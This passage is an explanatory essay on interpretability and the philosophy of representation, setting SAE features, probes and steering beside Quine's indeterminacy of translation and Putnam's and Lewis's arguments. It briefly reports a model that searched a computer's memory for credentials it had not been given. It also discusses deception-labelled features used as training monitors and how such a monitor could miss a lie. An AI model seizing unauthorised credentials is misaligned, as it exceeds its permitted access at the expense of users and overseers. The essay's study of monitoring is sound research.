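# Can interpretability determine what an AI system's internal representations mean?

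## What does it mean to say that an internal state represents something?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model, while most other AI research studies what the model produces. Today it usually focuses on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose settings a training procedure gradually adjusts until the network predicts text well. Developers design the training, but nobody writes the resulting computation. Researchers can read every number in that computation exactly, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, it is far from obvious how to get from knowing these numbers to understanding what the system is doing.

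Much interpretability work consists of finding patterns in the numbers inside a model and naming them after what researchers think each one represents, such as deception, the plural, or the Golden Gate Bridge. Each name is a claim about meaning, and philosophers have long worried about such claims. W. V. Quine argued that no amount of observation could single out one correct translation of an unknown language. Whether interpretability researchers are better placed than Quine's translator depends on what evidence they have.

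### A pattern with the label "deception"

*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt, 2025) used the language model Llama 3.3 70B and a catalogue of its internal patterns from the company Goodfire. Each pattern came with a short English label, such as "Acts of deception and dishonesty" or "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". Some labels concerned roleplay.

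Labels like these are usually based on when a pattern is active. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the common procedure, in which an automated pipeline collects the inputs that activate the pattern most and infers a concept they share. If those inputs are mostly stories of fraud and cover-ups, the label will mention deception.

Berg and colleagues then suppressed or amplified two to four of the patterns. Meanwhile, they prompted the model to keep its attention on its own act of focusing and asked whether it was conscious at that moment. The model said yes in 96% of 50 trials with the patterns suppressed and in 16% with them amplified. Its average truthfulness score on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, was 0.44 under suppression and 0.20 under amplification.

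From this, Berg and colleagues suggested that the patterns track honesty in general and that, on a face-value reading, the model may be playing a role when it denies having experiences. This conclusion depends heavily on the labels. Suppose the same patterns had been labelled "giving the stock answer". The main figures would look much the same, because disclaimers of consciousness and popular misconceptions are both stock answers, but the conclusion would be much less striking. This alternative reading does not easily explain why suppression produced no claims of experience when the model had received one of the control prompts. Berg and colleagues also found little change in the model's willingness to produce violent or toxic text, which counts against the idea that they had merely loosened its safety training, though they do not rule out some interference of that kind. The experiment shows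 that the patterns affect the answers, but it does not settle what the patterns mean.

### The tools

When a language model processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or fragment of a word. After "The keys to the cabinet", later layers use the activation at "cabinet", among others, to predict "are" rather than "is".

A list of numbers is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and a direction is an arrow of length one in that space. To measure how strongly an activation points along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, the activation (3, 1) has a strength of 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6), which has a strength of 4.6. Subtracting 2.6 times the direction from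 the original activation brings the strength to zero and leaves the part at right angles to the direction unchanged. When researchers say that they amplified or removed a concept, they have often done only this arithmetic. They are assuming that concepts correspond to directions. This assumption has counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

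A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property, chosen in advance by the researcher, in a model's activations. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) gives the example of grammatical number. A researcher collects sentences with singular and plural subjects, trains the probe on the activations at one layer, and tests whether it can sort new sentences.

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, starts without such a choice. It is a second network that learns a large list of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Training minimises a loss with two parts:

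loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Here h is the activation, ĥ is the rebuilt version, and each z is how strongly one entry on the list contributes. The first part penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises using many entries, and the researcher sets λ to control how much that matters. Suppose the list holds the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The first two directions rebuild it exactly with strengths 3 and 4, at a penalty of 7λ. The third rebuilds it exactly on its own with strength 5, at a penalty of 5λ, and so gives the lower loss. Only the preference for sparsity separates the two descriptions, and the researcher introduced that preference because they expected few concepts to be active at once.

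Researchers usually call the entries on the learned list features, although a second training run can yield a different list. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) cites a well-known case in which a feature in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning that feature up made the model talk about the bridge.

That last step is an intervention, which means changing an internal state and observing what else changes. Interventions matter because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations damaged its ability to match verbs to subjects, showing that the model was relying on that information.

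### Vehicle and content

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" sometimes for a direction inside the model and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind have long drawn between the vehicle, which is the internal state that represents something, and the content, which is what it represents. On a road sign, the vehicle is a triangle of painted metal and the content is the bend ahead, which nobody could discover just by measuring the metal. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) blurs this distinction when it describes activations as long lists of numbers and adds, in the same short passage, that they encode Claude's thoughts. Anyone with access to the model can check that activations are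 lists of numbers, but the claim that they encode thoughts ascribes content to them and needs an argument.

Millière and Buckner report that naturalistic theories of representation have converged on two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must reliably carry information about that thing, which a probe can test, and the system must use that information in its further processing, which an intervention can test. A direction for grammatical number, for example, can meet both conditions.

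A state could pass both tests and its content would still be undetermined. Suppose flies reliably cause a neural state in a frog, and that state makes the frog snap. Now and then a bee causes it too. The state could mean *fly*, in which case the frog is sometimes wrong, or it could mean *fly or bee*, in which case the frog is always right. A theory that looks only at causes has to choose the second reading, and then nothing could ever count as a mistake. This is a serious defect, because the capacity to be wrong is what separates a representation from a mere effect, such as a reflex. The usual repair appeals to function. On this view, the state means *fly* because selection, or training in the case of a network, preserved it for its role in dealing with flies. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* says that a serious theory for machine learning must likewise explain how a state gets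 a determinate content when it has causal and statistical relations to many things.

Once researchers have settled on a candidate content for a state and a standard of correctness, they can run a finer test. Suppose the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe decodes "plural" from the activation, and pushing the activation towards "singular" corrects the verb, then the state probably misrepresented the subject's number and caused the error in the text. Millière and Buckner point out that this test presupposes the standard of correctness, so it cannot supply one.

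Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes using SAE features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts to flag worrying episodes during training. The pipeline discarded groups of episodes in which a feature was active because the model was only reading about the concept, or was writing fiction in which a character invoked it. Discarding them is sensible for monitoring, but they are also evidence about what the features represent. They are at least as consistent with a feature that represents the topic of deception, wherever it comes up, as with one that represents the model's own deception.

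A concept here is a representation that a system can reuse across many cases and combine with others. A model with a concept of deception would use it when summarising a fraud trial, predicting what a con man in a novel says next, and considering misleading a user. It could also combine it with other concepts to represent *deceived by a friend* or *too honest to deceive*. An internal state can correlate with deception without meeting these conditions. For example, if the lies in a training set happen to be longer than the truths, a probe for lying may be measuring length.

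Behavioural tendencies are easier to mistake for concepts, because features for them pass intervention tests. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) counted a response as deceptive if the model failed to reveal a secret key. The experimenters steered features up or down and stored the 112 that flipped the outcome as "deception features". Each evidently can affect whether the model reveals the key, but a feature for discretion or for refusing requests would also qualify. On the standard philosophical definition, which Williams and colleagues cite, to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and a model can keep a secret without causing any false belief.

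Steering sometimes gives evidence that a feature is more than a simple tendency to act in a certain way. In one episode, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for credentials it had not been given, while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. If the feature were only a push towards risky action, turning it up should have produced more searching. Turning it down did lead the model to pursue the task by ordinary means, but turning it up often led the model to stop and refuse, calling the task unsafe. Anthropic interprets the feature as encoding the transgressive action together with a negative connotation. That looks more like a concept than a push, since one state feeds into different processes with different results, although the meaning "something alarming is going on" would probably fit the same data.

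### Two ways for a question to stay open

Suppose "deception" and "withholding information" both fit everything a laboratory has recorded about a feature. This could be either of two problems, which call for different responses.

A driver returns to a parked car and finds a dent in the door. A shopping trolley or another car could have made it. No camera covered the spot and the driver may never find out, but something in particular hit that door. This is an example of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses, though one of them may be true.

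Suppose a family has a rule against screens at dinner, and one evening a child brings an e-reader to the table. The parents hadn't thought about e-readers when they made the rule, and a complete record of what they said and thought at the time would not settle whether the rule covers e-readers. They can decide now, but they would be making the rule more precise, and it would be odd to say they had discovered what it meant all along. This is a case of indeterminacy, in which no fact makes one of the rival interpretations right, even given all the evidence.

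The difference between an underdetermined label and an indeterminate one matters in practice to someone who relies on a monitor built from the feature when deciding whether to release a model. If the label is underdetermined, the two readings may give different answers in an untested case, such as a model that lies while volunteering plenty of information. If the feature tracks withholding, the monitor would miss the lie. Further tests are therefore worthwhile, and until they are done it is prudent to plan for the less convenient reading. If the label is indeterminate, the readings agree on everything that any test could reveal, including future behaviour, and the monitor predicts as well as before. But a statement like "this model is not representing deception" would be true on one acceptable reading and false on another, so a regulator who insisted on a verdict would be asking for a choice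 between readings that no measurement could settle.

Researchers disagree about whether a trained network has a single correct explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that it does, in terms of the network's own learned structures, and that human explanations match it more or less closely. Williams and colleagues question whether there is one true way of dividing a network into parts, and would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This disagreement is about mechanisms, and someone could accept that a network has a unique mechanism while still doubting that this settles what its parts represent.

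### In what sense a language model is alien

These difficulties rarely matter when people interpret each other, because humans have similar bodies and grow up among similar objects. A listener who assumes that a stranger's concepts are roughly the usual ones will mostly be right. A system is alien, in the sense used here, when its training, inputs and internal organisation differ from ours, so that we cannot assume it shares our concepts.

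*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) describes other uses of the word "alien". Writers apply it to machines with unfamiliar profiles of ability, machines with inscrutable goals, and ideas that humans could understand but were unlikely to think of. The paper argues that a model could be alien in a stronger sense, by using distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. In the weaker sense, an alien system might still share all of our concepts, but we would have to learn that by studying it.

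*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons not to presume the finding, collecting cases in which networks reach familiar answers in unfamiliar ways. One small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, using a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would simply carry over. Some image classifiers have recognised elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape. Others identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them, so a state with the obvious label "fish" would have been active partly because of the fingers.

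Present language models are a mixed case because they learn from human text. The people who wrote that text were using human concepts and dealing with the world those concepts describe, and later stages of training fit the model to human preferences. Pierucci and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that a model first learns to simulate many characters and that further training selects one of them as the Assistant, whose dispositions can be described in approximately human psychological terms. A rival hypothesis is that some quite different underlying agent is playing the Assistant as a part. We cannot tell which is right from the model's text alone, and Sharkey and colleagues warn against inferring human-like processing from human-like writing. Training on human text makes a model more likely to share our concepts than a system not trained on it. It also makes it harder to notice when the model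 lacks them, since a model that learned from our descriptions of lying will write about lying in our words, whatever internal distinctions it uses.

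## Why did Quine think translation has no single right answer?

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) asked whether the evidence alone could settle how to translate a language. He imagined a linguist who arrives among people no outsider has met, with no dictionary or interpreter, and who can observe only how they behave and what is happening around them. He called this task radical translation. He concluded that two linguists could write conflicting manuals for translating the whole language, that both could fit everything the speakers were disposed to say, and that no fact would make either one right.

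Quine had two arguments for conclusions of this kind, one about what individual words refer to and the other about whole sentences. They rest on different premises, and some of the best-known objections affect only one of them.

### What the linguist can find out

A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in many situations and note whether the speaker assents, dissents or does neither. Waiting for more remarks would be a poor test. Suppose the language has three sentences that mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker volunteers only one at a time, so the linguist would never learn that someone who said "Rabbit" would have agreed to "Animal" as well.

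To learn from speakers' answers to questions, the linguist must be able to tell yes from no. Suppose speakers answer with "Evet" or "Yok". The linguist can repeat people's own remarks back to them. If they usually respond with "Evet", that word probably means yes. The linguist can also answer their remarks with each word and see which they take more calmly. Neither test is conclusive, and a linguist who later runs into extraordinary trouble may have to revise the guess.

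Quine then used only this kind of evidence to define a stand-in for a sentence's meaning, which he called its stimulus meaning. If a linguist shows a speaker an empty field and asks "Gavagai?", the speaker says no. When a rabbit appears and the linguist asks again, the speaker says yes. The sight of the rabbit prompted the assent, so it belongs to the affirmative stimulus meaning of "Gavagai" for that speaker at that time. In general, a stimulation *s* belongs to a sentence's affirmative stimulus meaning if there is some stimulation *s′* such that the speaker would dissent when asked after *s′* and then assent when asked again after *s*. The negative stimulus meaning contains the stimulations that would turn a yes into a no, and the full stimulus meaning is the pair. The definition requires a change of answer because an informed speaker would assent to "Someone is away tracking a giraffe"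 all day, whatever was in view.

The stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye, and their equivalents for the other senses. They are not rabbits, since a convincing fake would prompt the same answer. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning if the same patterns would prompt the same answers from the speaker and the linguist. Whether they do is a matter of fact, though the linguist can get it wrong. Interpretability researchers who label a feature from the inputs that activate it most are collecting something like an affirmative stimulus meaning, with activation in place of assent.

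The method works best for what Quine called observation sentences, on which nearly everyone who saw the same scene would give the same verdict. It fails for "Bachelor", because whether a speaker assents on seeing a man depends on what the speaker knows about him. The linguist can still discover that a given speaker would assent to "Bachelor" and "Unmarried man" in exactly the same circumstances. The linguist can also identify some logical words. For example, an expression is a negation if adding it turns every short sentence that people accept into one they reject, and vice versa. The linguist can also identify sentences that people would accept whatever they were shown.

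To translate everything else, the linguist divides the utterances into recurring parts, treats these as words, and pairs them with English words and constructions. Quine called these pairings analytical hypotheses. A manageable list of them yields translations for infinitely many sentences, including sentences about ancestors or the origin of the world, which can't be confirmed by what is happening when they are spoken. The list must agree with what the linguist has already established, but it goes far beyond that. The extra translations may never cause trouble in practice, but Quine didn't count this as evidence for them, because "mishap is impossible" where nothing could count as a mistake.

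Quine thought that becoming bilingual would help a linguist translate only some sentences. A linguist who learned the language as a child does could translate "Bachelor" by noticing when they would assent to it in each language. For more theoretical sentences, they would still need analytical hypotheses, as if their English-speaking half were interviewing the other half. Quine was willing to grant that a bilingual's way of pairing sentences exists somewhere in their nerves. But a second bilingual could pair the sentences in an incompatible way and still speak each language exactly as the first one does.

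### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Whenever a rabbit is in view, so is an undetached part of it, such as an ear, and so is a rabbit stage, a brief slice of the rabbit's life. The one-word sentence "Gavagai" therefore has the same stimulus meaning as "Rabbit", "Undetached rabbit part" and "Rabbit stage". As terms, these three apply to different things, since one rabbit has many parts and many stages. Pointing does not settle which of them translates "gavagai", because anyone who points to a rabbit also points to a part and a stage of it.

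To ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, while pointing to an ear and then to a foot, the linguist first needs a translation of "is the same as". Suppose the speakers use an expression, "zup", that seems to mean this. The linguist could then translate the exchange using either of two manuals, as follows.

| Expression or situation | Rabbit manual | Rabbit-part manual |
|---|---|---|
| "gavagai" | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
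| "zup" | is the same as | is part of the same animal as |
| "This gavagai zup that gavagai", pointing to the ear and foot of one rabbit | true | true |
| The same sentence, pointing to two different rabbits | false | false |

Speakers who answer correctly will give the same answers under either manual. Counting requires similar adjustments: where one manual has "There are two rabbits", the other needs something like "There are rabbit parts from two animals". Quine held that the words for sameness, number and plurality depend on each other, so a translator could always offset a change to one by changing the others.

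Any working linguist would choose "rabbit", reasoning that a short word more probably stands for a conspicuous whole than for a part of it. Quine thought this was a good rule as long as nobody mistook it for a law about how people speak. He seems to have dismissed the possibility of such a law too quickly for human speakers, since psychologists could test whether people generally pick out whole bodies before parts. The rule has much less support when the speaker may not perceive the world as humans do.

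In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), Quine gave an example from Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" contains a numeral, a classifier, and a word for the animal. A grammarian can attach the classifier to the numeral, which gives a form of "five" used for animals, followed by a word that applies to each ox. Or the grammarian can attach the classifier to the last word. That word then means cattle in bulk, as "water" means water in bulk, and adding the classifier gives "head of cattle". The phrase means "five oxen" on both analyses, but they disagree about what the last word refers to. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), Quine used this case to show that the reference of a term can be unsettled even when the translation of the sentence is settled.

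Sometimes a choice about terms does change the truth of a sentence. Quine credited the philosopher Gilbert Harman with an example from mathematics, where there are several ways to define numbers as sets. John von Neumann defined each number as the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. Ernst Zermelo defined each number as the set whose only member is the number before it, so 5 contains only 4. "3 is a member of 5" is therefore true on one translation into set theory and false on the other. Quine admitted that the example is limited, because the sentence is nonsense outside set theory.

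### Shuffling the referents

A more general argument does not depend on any particular word, unlike the rabbit example, which leaves the impression that a cleverer question might settle the matter. Reynolds, in *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference*, calls it Quine's favourite argument for the view that nothing settles what words refer to. A proxy function assigns each object a stand-in, called its proxy, and no two objects share a proxy. We can reinterpret a language by taking each name to refer to the proxy of whatever it used to refer to, and each predicate to be true of the proxies of whatever it used to be true of.

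Suppose a dog, a cat and a parrot sit in a ring facing the centre. The cat is on the dog's left, the parrot is on the cat's left, and the dog is on the parrot's left. The language has one name, "Rex", which refers to the dog, and one predicate, "is furry", which is true of the dog and the cat. Each animal's proxy is the neighbour on its left.

| | Original reading | Shuffled reading |
|---|---|---|
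| "Rex" refers to | the dog | the cat |
| "is furry" is true of | the dog and the cat | the cat and the parrot |
| "Rex is furry" | true | true |
| "Everything is furry" | false, because of the parrot | false, because of the dog |
| "Something other than Rex is furry" | true, because of the cat | true, because of the parrot |

On the shuffled reading, "is furry" means "has a furry animal on its right". The two readings would also agree on which sentences are true if the facts changed. For example, if someone shaved the cat, "Something other than Rex is furry" would become false on both readings.

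The same reasoning covers every sentence of the language. Write *d* for the thing that a name used to refer to, *F* for the set of things that a predicate used to be true of, *p*(*d*) for the proxy of *d*, and *p*(*F*) for the set of proxies of the things in *F*. Since no two objects share a proxy,

*d* belongs to *F* if and only if *p*(*d*) belongs to *p*(*F*).

So a simple sentence like "Rex is furry" keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" do too, because their truth values depend only on those of the sentences they contain. The same holds for sentences with "everything" and "something", because every animal in the ring is the proxy of exactly one animal, so a claim about all the proxies is a claim about all the animals. Unlike the rabbit-part manual, this scheme works without reinterpreting "is the same as".

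The philosopher Hilary Putnam extended the argument in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981). He used the sentence "A cat is on a mat" to show that we can't pin down what a sentence's words refer to even if we know whether it is true now and when it would be true in other possible situations.

| Possible situation | "cat" applies to | "mat" applies to | "A cat is on a mat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree | cherries | trees | true |
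| Some cat is on a mat and no cherry is on a tree | cats | mats | true |
| No cat is on a mat | cherries | quarks | false |

The reinterpreted sentence is true in exactly the same possible situations as the ordinary one. But in the actual world, where there are cats on mats and cherries on trees, the word "cat" in the reinterpreted sentence applies to cherries.

Putnam proved the general result in an appendix, and *Putnam's model theoretic argument* (Iseda, 1997) illustrates a simplified version with three words and five individuals. The construction shuffles the things that exist in each possible situation and makes every predicate apply to the proxies of the things it applied to before. By the same reasoning as in the ring example, every sentence keeps its truth value in every situation. The reading will be new as long as at least one predicate, in at least one situation, applies to some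 things and not to others, because shuffling can't change a predicate that applies to everything or to nothing.

A natural objection is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, cause people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to our theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" along with everything else. Many philosophers find this unconvincing, because they are proposing that causation itself fixes reference, whatever the word "cause" refers to. David Lewis suggested a different constraint, that some properties are by nature better candidates for reference than others. Putnam's proof shows that the truth values of sentences, even across all possible situations, do not determine what words refer to, but it leaves open whether something else does.

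### From physical theory to whole sentences

By 1970, Quine thought that readers were paying too much attention to his rabbit example. He wrote that the real ground of his doctrine was "very different, broader and deeper". His argument begins with physics, where two theories can contradict each other and still agree about every possible observation, including those nobody will ever make. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* mentions theories that differ about the geometry of space but compensate by differing about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. In theory A, for instance, space is curved and measuring rods keep their length. In theory B, space is flat and the rods change length by just enough to produce the same measurements.

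Suppose the linguist wants to translate the work of a foreign physicist. She can match the physicist's observation sentences with her own by their stimulus meanings. For the theoretical sentences she needs analytical hypotheses, which she ultimately justifies by showing that the observations implied by the theory match up. But A and B imply the same observations, so even if she accepts A herself, she is free to translate the physicist as believing either A or B.

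Quine allowed that one translation might be much simpler than the other, in which case the linguist should use it. If both were hopelessly convoluted, she might decide that the physicist believes neither theory or has no coherent theory at all. But A and B might also do about equally well, each a little awkward in different places. New experiments would not help her then, because the theories predict the same results. Questioning the physicist would not help either, because the questions and answers would be in the foreign language, and their translations would depend on which manual she used. A sentence translated as "Space is curved here" with one manual might be translated as "The rods have shrunk here" with the other. A linguist who accepts A would count the first as true and the second as false.

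This goes further than the shuffling argument, in which every sentence kept its truth value. But Quine was explicit that it depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. Someone who thinks that only the most speculative parts are open has to accept indeterminacy only in translating those parts. Quine himself thought that observation leaves open even ordinary statements about ordinary objects, and that their translation is therefore indeterminate too. *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* likewise treats indeterminacy as a matter of degree, but concludes that the degree is probably low.

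Quine also weakened the premise about physics over time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, he later almost gave up the claim that such theories contradict each other, and came to treat them as logically compatible rivals that nobody can convert into each other term by term. If A and B can both be true, it is much less clear that a translator who attributes B to the physicist disagrees with one who attributes A.

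### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky replied in 1968 that every science goes beyond its data, and nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. In his view, linguistics is no different, so even if the evidence is compatible with two translation manuals, one of them may be correct. This objection applies most directly to the argument from physics, but it also challenges anyone who concludes that there is no right answer because the evidence cannot determine which answer is right.

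Quine answered that Chomsky had missed the distinction he was drawing. Suppose we accept a complete physical theory. Other theories may fit the evidence too, but the one we accept specifies what there is, down to the last particle in the speakers' bodies. Quine claimed that both manuals would still fit. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this answer relies on his physicalism, on which nothing in the world changes unless something physical does. If both manuals fit all the physical facts, there are no further facts that could settle which is right.

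*The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* makes the point precise by defining two kinds of equivalence. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same distributions of fundamental physical states. The two theories of geometry are empirically equivalent but describe different physical worlds. Quine needs the two translation manuals to be physically equivalent as well. The paper also argues that this distinction creates a problem for Quine, because anyone who accepts it must also accept a division he famously rejected, the sharp one between sentences that are true by their meaning alone and sentences that are true because of how the world is.

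Quine's answer to Chomsky shows that indeterminacy would be more than ordinary scientific uncertainty, but it does not show that translation is indeterminate. The argument from physics moves from manuals that fit all of a speaker's verbal behaviour to manuals that fit all the physical facts. That step is justified only if facts about behaviour are the only physical facts that bear on what the speaker means. The philosopher Robert Kirk pressed this point in 1986, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a dilemma. If Quine assumes that the only facts about translation are which observation sentences match, he already has indeterminacy, and the argument from physics adds nothing. Without that assumption, his conclusion does not follow.

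Quine regarded internal differences between speakers as irrelevant to what their language means, because people learn a language from others who can observe only their public behavior. He also warned against expecting a separate brain mechanism for every distinction we draw in talking about the mind. The warning is fair, but it does not rule out finding mechanisms for some of those distinctions. His point about learning applies better to words than to a language model's internal states, which are not part of any public language.

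### Evans and Searle

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), the Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans attacked the argument from reference by considering how words combine. Suppose the speakers have a word "blap", which they apply to white things. If "gavagai" is true of rabbit parts, they should accept "blap gavagai" when they see a brown rabbit with one white foot, since the foot is a white rabbit part. Instead, they accept it only when the whole rabbit is white. A defender of the rabbit-part manual could translate "blap" as "is part of a white animal". But the speakers also call the brown rabbit's white foot "blap", and that foot is not part of a white animal. The rabbit-part manual must then give "blap" different meanings in different combinations, whereas the rabbit manual can translate it as "white" throughout.

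Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they replied that further adjustments are always available, however odd they make the translation look. Whether this reply is enough depends on whether a translation's simplicity is evidence that it is correct. Scientists normally take a simple explanation of someone's behaviour as evidence about what produces it. By that standard, Evans has a strong case that "gavagai" does not refer to rabbit parts. If simplicity is only a convenience for translators, he has shown just that the rabbit-part manual is harder to use.

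Evans's argument is much weaker against proxy functions. A shuffled interpretation changes every predicate in the same way, so "white" can mean "has a white animal on its right" in every combination, and sentences containing those combinations stay true or false as before. Evans's argument does not affect the argument from physics, which does not depend on any assumption about what individual words refer to.

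*The Price of Inscrutability* raises a problem that does apply to shuffling. If the permutation arguments work, they also seem to allow a different shuffle at every moment, so that a word's reference could keep changing. Ordinary reasoning seems to depend on reference staying the same. We infer "Some dog is furry" from "Rex is furry" and "Rex is a dog", but we couldn't justifiably do so if "Rex" referred to a different animal in each sentence. A sceptic could accept that reference might change in this way, but would then need to explain why such inferences are reliable.

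In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), John Searle objected that Quine's conclusion is plainly false in one's own case. Quine accepted that his arguments, if they work, apply to a neighbour's English and to one's own as well as to a foreign language. But Searle said he knew perfectly well that by "rabbit" he meant rabbits and not undetached rabbit parts. Quine's example works only because everyone who follows it understands that difference. Searle concluded that if a theory of meaning based on behaviour cannot capture the difference, the theory is wrong. If he is right, both of Quine's arguments contain a mistake, because both deny that there is a fact for speakers to know.

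Quine's answer was that we take the words of our own language at face value. "Rabbit" refers to rabbits, but the sentence "My word 'rabbit' refers to rabbits" also comes out true on a shuffled interpretation if it reinterprets "refers" too. Knowing that the sentence is true does not settle which interpretation is right. Searle would say that he knows what he means, and that this is more than knowing that a certain sentence is true. Neither seems likely to persuade the other until they settle what introspection can reveal. Even if Searle is right, his point would be of little use to someone interpreting another mind, because they don't have its first-person view, and asking a language model what it means produces more text to interpret.

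### What the thesis claims

On Quine's view, translation is still possible, and some manuals are better than others. A manual that translated "Gavagai" as "It is raining" would fail because speakers assent to "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit in dry weather. Quine also allowed for real differences between languages that do not depend on the choice of manual. He mentioned islanders who are said to call pelicans their half-brothers. They have a short sentence they accept when shown either a half-brother or a pelican, and English has no such short sentence. An observer can establish this without deciding what the islanders' words refer to.

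There can still be a truth about what "rabbit" refers to, even if translation has no single right answer. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* reads Quine as accepting that an English speaker's word "rabbit" does in fact refer to rabbits, and that this would have been false if English had developed differently. On this reading, no fact makes one complete scheme of reference correct over an equally good rival. Someone who uses one of the schemes can make true and false statements within it, but cannot mix translations from the two.

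If Quine was right, two linguists with rival translation manuals could both have done their work perfectly. Each could predict what the speakers would say and talk with them without difficulty. More fieldwork, or even a complete description of the physical world, would not show that one of them was wrong, because neither linguist would have missed anything.

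## Does seeing inside the system settle what its states mean?

Quine's linguist could watch the speakers and question them, but could not look inside their heads. An interpretability researcher can read every activation in a network, change any of them, and run the network again on the same input. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) imagines scientists with this kind of access to brains, and notes that researchers studying artificial networks often have it already, limited mainly by computing power. Quine thought that even a complete physical description of the speakers would be compatible with both translation manuals. But his argument assumed that only behaviour bears on meaning, and anyone who rejects that assumption has to ask what the internal facts contribute.

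### Solving for Karl

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means by his words. Our knowledge includes his movements, the light and sound that reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what he would have done if things had gone differently. The task is to "solve for the rest", which means working out his beliefs and desires, and the conditions under which his sentences are true.

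Lewis used the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise a question about how physical facts fix facts about the mind, not to propose a research project. He assumed that physical facts settle mental facts to the extent that anything does, so two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they believe. If the interpreter still found two equally good answers, no evidence would be missing, so the answer would be indeterminate.

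The interpreter needs principles that connect particles to beliefs. Lewis took these principles from common sense. One is that people mostly do what their beliefs and desires give them good reason to do. He conceded to Quine that, without some further constraint, the truth conditions of whole sentences do not settle what their words refer to. He also conceded that when no interpretation fits every principle perfectly, several compromises may be equally good, as with the confused desires of a compulsive thief. But he would not accept that two interpretations could fit all the principles perfectly and still disagree about beliefs, desires or truth conditions. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that "we have not yet found all the constraints".

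Lewis called this a credo, which seems right. When a set of equations has two solutions, it makes sense to check for a missing equation, but there may not be one.

### Thought logging

Nobody has the physical facts about a real Karl, but the philosopher David Chalmers observes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that the task is much closer to a real one for AI systems. In his version, which he calls computational interpretation, the interpreter starts from a network's structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with any relevant facts about its environment. From these, the interpreter works out the network's propositional attitudes, which are states like belief and desire that involve a stance towards a claim that could be true or false.

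Chalmers thinks a list of active concepts would leave out too much. If *kill* and *humans* are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete claim could be a goal, a prediction, or something the model is only supposing. He therefore proposes a thought logger, which would take the facts about a system and list its attitudes over time. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, and the resulting goal of making that move.

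An experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues comes fairly close to this in a small domain. They trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or showing it a board. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2026) reports that probes could then identify whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the experimenters edited the activations to change the probes' readings, the network's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. But to train such a probe, a researcher has to choose claims about the board in advance and know which of them are true. Chalmers adds that the method works for belief-like states but has no obvious extension to goals.

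Nobody has a complete theory of what gives internal states their content. In principle, such a theory would determine what the logger should write. Chalmers says that most theories appeal to the information a state carries or to how a system uses the state, and that theories based on use "often leave many indeterminacies".

A small calculation shows how this can happen. An AI agent is deciding whether to back up a disk before working on it. Decision theory scores each option by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Here are two readings of the agent's beliefs and desires:

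| | Reading A | Reading B |
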